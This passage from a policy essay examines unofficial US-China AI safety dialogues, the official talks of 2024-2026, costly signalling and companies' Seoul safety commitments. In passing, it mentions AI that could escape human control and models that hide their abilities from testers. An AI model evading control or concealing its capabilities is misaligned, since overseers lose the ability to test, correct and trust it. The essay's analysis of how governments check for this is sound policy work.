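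It is less clear how far that group can change policy at home. Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that CnAISDA had not yet turned its international work into substantive safety rules for Chinese developers. They couldn't establish its exact relationship to the government or which department had backed it, but they thought Xi's recent remarks on AI risk might reflect the group's influence.

China's leaders also hear from other experts. In April 2025 the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI, and the official account included a warning of "unprecedented risks". Zheng Nanning, a scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed them. He is on none of the four IDAIS lists, and Concordia AI reports that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced systems. Three months after the session,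 he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025, and nobody from DeepSeek has signed an IDAIS statement either.

Zheng's warning is good news for people who worry about AI, because it came from someone with access to the leadership who wasn't one of the usual participants in the dialogues. It also suggests that Chinese leaders could come to worry about AI without them.

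The dialogues do give some access. Chen Jining, the Shanghai Party secretary who received Hinton in July 2025 at a meeting Yao also attended, is on the Politburo. Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and technology. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders of IDAIS, went further in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy. He didn't name a policy.

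In March 2024, IDAIS scientists presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing. Two months later, China and the United States held official talks in Geneva. Carnegie Endowment reports that China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, while the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The red lines don't seem to have affected whom China sent.

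AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai, a scholar at a Chinese state academy, called in January 2026 for the official talks to resume, and that Fu Ying argued in February for cooperation on catastrophic risks. In May the two governments agreed to a new dialogue. Fu and Zhao may have helped bring this about, or they may have known what their government was already considering.

### Access to leaders in the United States

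American participants' access to power depends much more on who won the last election. Kahl and Beran both served under Biden, so their access to the White House was bound to fall when Trump took office. Chinese advisers can also lose favour, but they don't all lose it at once. NPR reported in September 2026 that some participants found the Trump administration less engaged with the dialogues than its predecessors had been.

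Singer and colleagues saw minimal American interest in dealing with CnAISDA in mid-2025, after the founding director of the US AI Safety Institute had resigned. The United States took part only at working level in a 2026 international meeting on AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The White House adviser who spoke there emphasised adoption and economic growth.

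The administration hasn't ignored the subject, since Bessent proposed the AI incident line that September. But the outsiders with the best access to Trump seem to be the heads of AI companies. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appeared with him at the G7 summit. Their companies have no one on the IDAIS lists, so IDAIS has its weakest links to the Americans who could most easily get its proposals heard.

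American participants can also go to Congress, as Senator Sanders's panel with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi showed. Congress controls budgets and can require companies to report incidents, but it doesn't negotiate with China. Sanders is also an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, the minority party.

Even a well-placed adviser may struggle to find the right official. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security. A scientist who persuades the testers may still have to persuade security officials and, in China, possibly several ministries.

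### Small groups that did change policy

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that small groups of like-minded experts have changed policy before. The political scientist Peter Haas called such groups "epistemic communities" in 1992. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. In his research on Mediterranean pollution, Haas found that governments tended to support stronger controls where ecologists had gained positions in the administration.

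Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control. In his account, a fairly small circle of American scientists and strategists worked out around 1960 why limits on weapons could make both superpowers safer. They argued, among other things, that missile defences could be dangerous because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Some members of the circle took jobs under Kennedy. Soviet officials slowly came to agree, partly through contacts such as Pugwash, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explicitly compares IDAIS to Pugwash, though Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting.

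Agreement among sympathisers is poor evidence of what a country's leaders think, but it can help people who want to change those leaders' minds, because a group that keeps arguing with itself gives officials nothing to adopt.

The same research suggests this works only when leaders know they are uncertain, the experts agree on more than their alarm, and some of those experts hold government positions. Leaders are clearly uncertain, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in. The AI scientists agree only in part. They share a fear of losing control, but Fu Ying and Bengio disagree about freely downloadable models, and researchers still can't agree on what counts as a model replicating itself. The Chinese members are fairly close to government, but most of the American members aren't.

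In Adler's account, the Americans won over their own government first and the Soviet Union afterwards. That order should worry the organisers of AI dialogues, because the Western scientists at IDAIS have met senior officials in Beijing while Washington has grown less interested. Haas and Adler also chose cases in which experts succeeded, and nobody has a list of the like-minded groups that met for ten years and changed nothing.

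### Adding sceptics and companies

One remedy is to invite people who don't already agree, because a statement they sign is stronger evidence of shared concern. Suppose a meeting that includes Chinese economic planners and some American China hawks has a 60% chance of producing a joint statement if China's elite shares the concern and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A statement would then raise the official's estimate that the elite shares the concern from 30% to 56%. But the chance of getting a statement would fall from about 92% to 32%, and organisers who have to show their funders a result may be unwilling to take that risk.

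Inviting sceptics has other drawbacks. Participants are less candid when they expect a colleague to repeat their remarks to a hostile congressional committee. Meetings can also spend their first day debating whether the problem exists, which the organisers hoped to avoid by choosing people who agreed that it does.

Company staff are not necessarily sceptics, as the 1,200 signatures show. Xu and Sun want more of them in the talks because they know how AI systems work in practice, and because technical cooperation, in Xu and Sun's view, would make the talks less political. That is plausible for talks about testing methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) had contributors from AI companies, government institutes and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it covers research priorities, which a company can endorse while giving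 up very little. A company would have to give up a great deal to accept a limit on training, and its engineers would come to talks about one with instructions. Their presence would also raise problems with leaks and export controls.

The National Committee's delegates want AI companies and telecommunications operators in future dialogues. They also suggest a separate AI dialogue on commercial deployment, compatible models and good commercial practice. Companies would have more reason to attend that than a meeting on catastrophic risks, but those risks could easily get less attention.

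As a cheaper option, Kimmel proposes that the US government request public comments on AI safety, as it did on its new trade board with China after the May 2026 summit. It could ask which safety efforts would suffer without the other government's involvement, what warning signs people see in the latest open-weight models, and which industry practices both governments might endorse. Contributors wouldn't need visas, and sceptics could respond as easily as supporters. However, companies would use their comments to promote their own interests and would leave out anything they didn't want the Chinese government to read.

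Wider consultation may also produce advice that governments don't want. The 2026 meeting on AI governance followed six months of consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first.

Organisers can combine different kinds of meeting. A like-minded group could draft a proposal, such as a list of incidents that should lead to a call, and then ask former negotiators and company security staff from both countries to criticise it. The drafters would lose some of their favourite ideas, but officials would get a list that had already withstood criticism from the people most likely to object to it.

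## Whether unofficial talks prepare or displace official negotiation

Even a proposal that has survived criticism from former negotiators will do little good if the meetings that produced it make governments less likely to negotiate. Supporters say unofficial dialogues prepare for official talks by working out subjects and wording in advance, while critics say they replace official talks. The best test available is the period from May 2024 to May 2026, when the United States and China held no official talks on AI but unofficial meetings continued.

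### Three ways to displace negotiation

Unofficial talks may take up the time of people negotiators need. Few officials know both China and advanced AI well, and few scientists are good at explaining AI to them. If this is a serious problem, it should occur mainly during official talks, when organisers and negotiators want the same people at the same time.

Unofficial dialogues probably take up little of officials' time. Suppose twelve dialogues each meet twice a year, and two officials each spend two hours briefing the participants before every meeting and two hours hearing from them afterwards. That comes to 192 hours a year, which is about five weeks of one person's time, or less than 2% of the working year of an office of six. Scientists may have to give up more. A specialist in testing models for biological risks might have to choose between a week in Shanghai and a week helping her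 own government write the tests.

Unofficial talks can also relieve public pressure on governments to negotiate. If they do, calls for official talks are likely to weaken as the unofficial ones become better known, and officials are likely to cite the unofficial ones when asked why they aren't negotiating. A secret meeting can't reassure the public, so this harm probably comes mostly from publicized meetings.

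A government can also stall official negotiations while citing the unofficial meetings as proof of its good faith. It would praise the meetings and agree to more of them, but avoid setting deadlines, naming staff or committing to anything another country could check. It gains most if its rival delays a measure in the meantime, such as a new export control. Otherwise, stalling only improves its reputation.

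### The official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese delegations that met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 had different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side was led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance. The science and industry ministries, the main planning agency and the internet regulator sent people in support. Beijing seemed to see the talks as a way to steady its whole relationship with Washington, as it had once seen climate talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which wanted to discuss safety, misuse and security.

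Hass blamed the "shambolic" meeting on poor preparation, which he said on the Brookings podcast had left the two sides with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. But Geopolitechs counts it as progress that the two governments could discuss the subject calmly at all. Each side called the talks constructive and expressed interest in continuing, but the talks produced no joint statement or project, and no second round followed. After Trump returned to office, his administration was lukewarm about safety talks and dealt with Beijing mostly over chips and computing power.

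The gap ended with the Beijing summit of May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to start an official dialogue. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the American account came from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, promising on CNBC a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

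In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. After the summit, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing said it was ready to keep talking, but repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026).

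It is unclear which meeting counts as the first. On 8 October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting, and the spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, counts the September exchange, which Bessent and He Lifeng chaired, as the first and gives 27 November as the date of the next. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. It remains unconfirmed whether the two sides met on 27 November and, if so, what they agreed.

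Bessent had set out what he expected from the dialogue on 10 November. He wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He was speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own Track II dialogues, so its members heard the official agenda directly from him.

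The Shenzhen summit took place nine days later, and Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the claim is hard to assess. Neither government put it in writing after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, and Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

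### What the two-year gap suggests

The two best-documented series of unofficial meetings did not become more frequent just before the official ones stopped, which makes displacement less plausible. Brookings and Tsinghua averaged about two rounds a year before Geneva and, if anything, slightly fewer afterwards. The first two IDAIS meetings were five months apart, and the next three came after gaps of six, ten and nine months. Other series may have started in the meantime, but Concordia's two totals are not comparable enough to confirm this.

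Going by the same dates, both series seem to have continued after May 2024 without meeting more often. This counts against the idea that experts rushed to fill a gap left by governments.

Competition for experts' time can't explain the gap, because there were no official negotiations for them to miss. The argument that unofficial talks reduce public pressure for official ones is a little stronger, but calls for official talks continued. Zhao Hai and Fu Ying made such calls in early 2026, and Sanders held his panel two weeks before Trump arrived in Beijing. No official in either government appears to have defended the gap by pointing to unofficial meetings. A critic could answer that the calls would have been louder without the meetings, because scientists who hope for another invitation have a reason to be polite. Feld admitted to something similar at Pugwash. Yet the Western signatories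 of the IDAIS statements include some of the best-known campaigners for stricter rules on AI, and attending doesn't seem to have made them less outspoken.

Stalling is a poor explanation too. The Trump administration had openly turned to deregulation, and a government that says it doesn't want new rules doesn't need a dialogue as cover. Beijing did want to look willing, and it raised AI as an area for cooperation when the leaders met in October 2025. But according to Geopolitechs, Washington was less interested than Beijing after January 2025.

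Export controls, elections and mistrust better explain the gap in official talks. In Geneva, China complained mainly about chip controls, and Biden had only eight months left in office at the time. In early 2025 the US put Zhipu and BAAI on the Entity List, and the two countries then spent much of the year in a trade war. These conditions would have made official talks difficult even without unofficial dialogues.

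Mistrust can't be the whole explanation, though, because it was still high when the gap ended. In the weeks before the Beijing summit, the United States sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying satellite images to Iran, and the White House accused Chinese groups of stealing American AI on an industrial scale. Prosecutors unsealed charges against the mayor of Arcadia 48 hours before Trump landed, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

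The sense of danger had grown by May. When Bessent announced the talks on CNBC, he described sudden jumps in the power of American models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos. Both governments were also worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Edelman similarly describes the Brookings dialogue as resting on mutual interest, not trust. Experts in the dialogues had been discussing non-state actors for some time and may have helped officials see them as a shared problem. But a model that could find serious weaknesses in software would probably have got officials' attention anyway.

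### How well unofficial talks prepared the official ones

The Geneva meeting is also a problem for supporters of Track II. By May 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times, and Hass and Kahl had published their advice on an official dialogue only a month earlier. People who had spent that long with Chinese experts must have known that Beijing would bring up chips, and unofficial talks are supposed to help produce a shared agenda. The officials still went in without one, so good preparation outside government did not make up for how little the governments had done themselves.

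This fits Kennedy's view, in the KPBS story, that Track II can prepare for official talks but can't make up for missing leadership. If he is right, critics who fear displacement overestimate the meetings, because people who want official negotiation are unlikely to be satisfied with a poor substitute.

The mismatch in priorities that spoiled the Geneva talks remains. KPBS reports that American officials still worry mostly about cyber weaknesses and loss of control, and Chinese officials about the stability of their regime and making their own hardware. Shanahan has nevertheless noticed a change among the Chinese participants he meets. They used to dwell on being behind, but some now say AI is too important not to discuss. An American negotiator would find that useful to know before deciding how to open the next round.

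Unofficial channels have also stayed open since the official talks resumed. On 12 November the Communist Party's International Department held its annual meeting in Beijing with American party representatives, businesspeople and policy experts. The next day Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told the American guests that the two countries should talk and cooperate more on AI, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). He may have been using the visitors to build support in Washington for official talks, but he would have said the same thing if China wanted to seem willing without committing itself.

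### Europe's human rights dialogue with China

Western governments have a much longer record of closed talks with China on human rights. In the early 1990s they regularly put forward a resolution criticising China at the UN Commission on Human Rights, and in 1995 it failed by a single vote. The European Union and China then started a confidential dialogue on human rights. China broke it off in 1996 when European governments backed another resolution. It resumed the dialogue in late 1997, after France, Germany and several other EU members declined to sponsor that year's resolution. In 1998 the EU's foreign ministers agreed that no member state would sponsor one at the next session.

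Critics say Europe gave up a form of public pressure that bothered Beijing and received private meetings in return. In *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China* (2015), the political scientist Katrin Kinzelbach reconstructed the meetings held between 1995 and 2010 and found little sign that they had improved human rights in China. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in October 1998 but has never ratified it. The dialogue has continued despite many calls from human rights organisations to suspend it.

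Even here, the dialogue may have been more of an excuse than a cause, since France and other members wanted to sell goods to China and might have dropped the resolution anyway. Still, this is the clearest example of displacement, because Europe stopped doing a specific thing at a known time.

The comparison applies only loosely to unofficial AI dialogues. The European talks were official, and the governments involved could trade a resolution for a meeting, which Bengio and Yao cannot do. The interests also differ. Europe wanted China to change how it treated its own citizens, and Chinese leaders saw little benefit in that, whereas a pathogen designed with AI could kill people in both countries.

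The European case is a better warning about the new official dialogue. Beijing could offer regular meetings on AI if Washington postponed its next round of chip controls, and American officials could come to treat the meetings themselves as the achievement. Xiao Qian's proposal that both governments avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue would be a small step toward such a trade. A month's pause does little harm, but the EU's restraint also began with a single session of the commission.

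### Whether delay favours China

Kimmel reports, but does not share, the hawks' argument that talk favours whichever side wants delay, and that this side is China. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute of Asia-Pacific studies at a Taiwanese university, similarly said after the Shenzhen summit that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (HeadTopics, *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*). He was discussing summits between leaders, where the United States can make real concessions, so his remark is only indirect evidence about Track II.

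The hawks' argument that delay helps the country that is behind depends on what Washington gives up to keep talking. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead. If both countries work at the same speed while their diplomats talk for a year, the Americans will still be nine months ahead. But if Washington holds back a chip restriction for that year to keep the talks alive, Chinese companies can buy more chips and might cut the lead to six months.

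The recent record is mixed. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. This suggests that talks had not made Washington complacent. But Washington lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, and Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks China has gained from an easing of the technology embargo. The Straits Times quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that Xi's team needs to "negotiate night and day" before the December G20 summit to head off further controls. That would be using talks to weaken restrictions, much as hawks suspect, although trying to talk a rival out of sanctions is also ordinary diplomacy.

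Delay can suit Americans too. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to Business Standard. If Washington expects to stay ahead, it has its own reason to prefer endless discussion of AI rules to an agreement, and a Chinese hawk could make much the same argument about stalling.

Unofficial talks are a weak way for either side to stall. Nobody at a Track II meeting can promise that the US government will hold back an export control, and American officials who want to impose one don't need to wait for the talks to finish. The risk of delay is greater if participants come home and recommend restraint to an administration that is already looking for a reason to hold back.

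### Trading chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" bargain, China would do more to make its AI safe and the United States would loosen its controls on chip exports. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment rejects the idea in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He argues that advanced AI safety is a complicated, constantly changing problem, so people make progress on it only if they want to solve it, and a government that tests its models as a favour to a foreign rival will test them half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only such a trade, he thinks Americans should walk away.

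The American half of the trade would also be harder to take back than the Chinese half. If Washington allows the sale of another 100,000 chips, Chinese companies can use them for years. Beijing could promise stricter testing in return and relax it a few months later, and the Americans might not find out.

There is a reasonable case against Sheehan's objection. Governments often reach agreements by trading concessions on different issues, and a reluctant partner can still hand over something that inspectors can check, such as a register of its large data centres. Refusing to discuss chips at all may also be unrealistic, since they were Beijing's main grievance in Geneva, and Bessent and He Lifeng handle both AI and trade. But the objection is strong against vague promises to take safety seriously, which are the easiest thing for Beijing to offer. For the same reason, unofficial participants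 would be wise to keep chips out of their safety proposals, even if they argue about export controls in another session.

### Safety work in parallel

Sheehan's alternative, "AI safety in parallel", requires very little agreement. He doubts that binding, enforceable agreements are possible at the moment. Each country would instead reduce the risks from its own systems because this protects its own people, whatever the other does. Americans and Chinese would meet to tell each other about new threats and compare ways of testing for them. Official talks would deal with the sensitive subjects and Track II with the rest.

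Sheehan would accept some risk of helping a rival build more capable models. He thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing models, without copying its controls on speech.

The other purpose of the meetings is to show each side how the other is dealing with the danger, so that leaders don't assume the worst. An American can't take a Chinese official's word that Beijing regards a risk as "very serious", but Sheehan says it often becomes clear in conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. This is plausible because expertise is harder to fake than good intentions. An official who claims that his country tests whether models can evade human control should be able to explain what the testers do about a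 model that hides its abilities. Sheehan acknowledges that a good answer doesn't prove the government will act on a bad test result.

This approach largely removes the reward for stalling, because neither government can gain much by dragging out the talks if neither is waiting for a treaty before it protects itself. It also suits the subjects that now have support in both countries. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next thing to discuss is what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose such duties on its own companies without the other's agreement.

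Parallel work does less about dangers that neither country can control alone. For example, if a limit on training makes a company stop while its foreign rivals continue, the company may lose its lead without making the world much safer. Sheehan concedes that his approach may be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. It also relies on each government wanting to act at home. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA. If Washington sets few safety requirements for its own companies, American participants will have few to explain to the Chinese, and Beijing will have another reason to think that the Americans are racing.

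## How to tell substantive from performative dialogue

Chinese participants who doubt what Americans tell them about safety would learn more from a costly signal. This is an act so expensive or hard to reverse that a party would be unlikely to take it unless it meant what it said.

A dialogue is substantive if it changes what the participants or their governments know or do, and performative if it only makes the participants look concerned about a risk. Outsiders can't watch the meetings, so they have to judge by what participants publish and what people do afterwards.

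### Costly signals in AI

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), when few people were discussing it. The paper uses four types of cost, which Quek had set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021):

- **Tying hands.** A government publicly promises to test its AI models, so breaking the promise would embarrass it.
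- **Sunk costs.** A government pays at the start and can't get the money back, for example by building a large testing centre.
- **Instalment costs.** A party commits itself to paying later, for example by accounting for how its data centres use AI chips year after year.
- **Reducible costs.** A party pays at the start but can recover some of the cost later, depending on what it does. A developer might invest in models whose workings people can inspect, which pays off if it uses the inspections to fix faults.

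Companies can send costly signals too. CSET's example of an instalment cost is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic gave up early customers, but outsiders couldn't easily tell how much of the delay came from caution and how much from an unfinished product.

An expensive step is convincing evidence of sincerity only if an insincere party would refuse to take it. Suppose a government wants its rival to believe that it will limit a dangerous use of AI. Being believed is worth $5 billion to the government if it is sincere and $2 billion if it isn't. Building a $3 billion testing centre would be convincing, because only a sincere government would do it.

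But an insincere government may have more to gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. A government that planned to use such a system against its rivals would badly want to keep them calm until it was ready. If being believed were worth $50 billion to that government, it would build the testing centre too. Patell and Guest add that a sincere government might change its mind once it had the power, or lose an election to people with other plans.

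Participants in an unofficial meeting can't spend their government's money or commit it to anything. A Chinese professor who criticises Beijing in public takes a real risk, but this is evidence of the professor's sincerity, not Beijing's. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as weak evidence because an insincere government can give them as easily as a sincere one. They do think regular contact can show whether intentions are changing and whether the other side finds a commitment believable.

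Dialogues can also help governments choose their signals. CSET recommends discussing costly signals with rival countries and including them in crisis exercises. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may judge their costs differently from governments. An American official might expect a new testing centre to reassure Beijing, while a Chinese expert might see it as part of a weapons programme. In a dialogue, the official could learn this before the centre is built.

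### Eight signs that outsiders can check

| Sign | What would count | What would not | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific text | An action, a threshold, a responsible office and a deadline | A call for "safe and controllable" AI | Recommend something both governments already do |
| Recorded disagreement | A published account of who disagreed and why | A mention of "frank" discussion | List familiar disputes and leave out the awkward ones |
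| Named participants and funders | Every delegate's employer and every large donor | "Leading experts" | Send money through another organisation, or list a government adviser only as a professor |
| Officials briefed on both sides | Dated confirmation from officials in both governments | An organiser's remark that governments know about the talks | Arrange a courtesy visit and publish the photograph |
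| Adoption in official text | A distinctive proposal from the dialogue, and an official who says where it came from | Wording that many groups already use | Recommend a policy just before its expected announcement |
| Joint technical product | A test, dataset or glossary that other people can use | A joint newspaper article | Let one side do the work and the other add its name |
| Survival through a political crisis | Meetings on difficult subjects while the governments aren't talking | Regular meetings in a calm year | Keep meeting but drop the difficult subjects |
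| Changed conduct | A participant's company or laboratory adopts a costly safeguard and explains why | Another signature on a pledge | Rename an existing practice, or quietly abandon the safeguard later |

The eight signs deserve different weights because some are much easier to produce than others. Organisers can publish a list of delegates in an afternoon, for example. A dialogue's survival is ambiguous evidence, since a government using the dialogue as cover also wants it to continue. Official adoption and changed conduct deserve the most weight because they require someone outside the organising team to act.

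### Three dialogues compared

The next table applies the signs to IDAIS, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and the digital economy dialogue's October 2025 agreement. "Unknown" means the answer depends on closed meetings, private briefings or decisions that nobody has explained publicly.

| Sign | IDAIS | Brookings–Tsinghua | Digital economy dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific text | Partly: named red lines, but no figures for thresholds | Partly: precise definitions, but few public proposals | Partly: one clear prohibition among vaguer appeals |
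| Recorded disagreement | No: consensus statements | Yes: the two governments' definitions appear side by side | Yes: differences over "safety" |
| Named participants and funders | Partly: signatories and hosts, but donors are less clear | Partly: funders and leading participants | Partly: all delegates, but no funders |
| Officials briefed on both sides | Chinese officials: yes. American officials: unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
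| Adoption in official text | Unknown: similar wording, but no clear official credit | Unknown: disputed credit for the 2024 nuclear statement | Unknown: similar subjects in later official talks |
| Joint technical product | No: policy statements only | Yes: a glossary, though not a safety test | No: only proposals for joint research |
| Survival through a political crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed conduct | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown |

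The digital economy "Consensus Agreement" is more candid than its title suggests. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner recorded that the two countries mean different things by "safety". The Chinese delegates also acknowledged that their country's retaliatory limits on rare earth exports could reduce its market share. Admitting a drawback of one's own government's policy carries some risk, so it is limited evidence that the delegates, at least, were sincere.

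The agreement's proposals vary in quality. It is clear what would violate a ban on cyberattacks against AI data centres, although proving who was responsible could be difficult. The advice to "redouble efforts to find common ground" on safety is too vague for readers to tell whether the governments have followed it. The delegates' most practical suggestion may be to make the two countries' testing methods interoperable, so that each could interpret the other's results without adopting the same standards.

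The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have a usable glossary but no clear route into government. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that governments had consistently expressed a need for such conversations, but he didn't name an office that had used the results. In China Focus, Li notes that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helps set American technical standards. He proposes designated contacts between the dialogues and the standards bodies in both countries. If one of those bodies adopted a definition and credited the glossary, supporters would have much better evidence than they have now.

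IDAIS is the best candidate for a dialogue that changed a participant's conduct. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the July 2025 meeting in the same month that it published its risk framework. The lab's researchers tested models using software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). The July meeting can't have caused work that was already finished, but contacts from earlier meetings may have helped. Zhipu AI, whose head signed the Beijing red lines, is a less encouraging case.

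### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework explains how a company will assess dangers and when it might decide not to release a model.

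The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before Seoul, but only Zhipu signed, according to Carnegie Endowment. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the deadline, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Three of the 20 signatories were then Chinese.

Many companies missed the deadline or did only part of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not fully met the commitment. Later that year, AI Frontiers called compliance worldwide "patchy" and reported that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises.

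Signatories have made little progress since then on publishing frameworks. In March 2025 *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, named seven signatories without one. By December only Nvidia had come off that group of seven, leaving Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American company Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that didn't fully meet the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts the remaining 12 companies as having published frameworks.

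The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers seven signatories, five of which had published frameworks. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral had not published one more than two years after signing. The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so METR's December list is the better evidence on them.

It can be hard to establish even whether a framework exists. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's list a month later and the institute's own 2026 index both contradict this. The researchers may have counted different documents, but anyone relying only on the November table would have thought a Chinese signatory had complied.

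Publishing a framework also doesn't stop a company from weakening it. The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached a dangerous threshold. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from February 2026 onwards. Some revisions may be improvements, but a policy that a company can rewrite every few months doesn't constrain it much.

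Several of these companies now say they would support a slowdown if their main rivals in the United States and China joined under terms everyone could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger or end it, or who would judge compliance. An offer with conditions nobody expects to be met commits a company to almost nothing, but it does let participants in a dialogue ask specific questions. They could ask each developer which rivals would have to join and what proof it would accept.

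Some Chinese safety work doesn't show up in a count of frameworks. For example, the December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies closely resembles the Seoul commitments. CAICT, a government-backed research academy, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT anonymised most of its results, so outsiders can't easily use them to check a particular company.

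All of this measures companies rather than dialogues, and a company may publish a framework because European law requires one, or weaken it because a competitor is catching up. The index scores also don't show that dialogue made a difference. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, although nobody from Alibaba signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also had no signatories, scored above 2.

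Nine companies are far too few for a proper comparison, and those most interested in safety may be the most likely to attend. The graders aren't independent of the dialogues either, since the panel of seven included Stuart Russell, a founder of IDAIS, and Zeng Yi, who signed its red lines.

### When visible results mislead

A useful dialogue may leave no public trace. For example, an official may learn that a proposal would offend Beijing and quietly drop it, leaving no new policy to find.

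A hypothetical example shows why a lack of visible influence is weak evidence that a dialogue was useless. Suppose that 20 out of 100 dialogues are useful and that official documents show signs of influence from five of them. Four of the 80 useless dialogues also appear to have had influence, by coincidence. A dialogue with visible signs of influence then has a 56% chance of being useful (five of nine). One without them has a 16% chance (15 of 91), only slightly below the original 20%. The signs are therefore better at identifying useful dialogues than useless ones.

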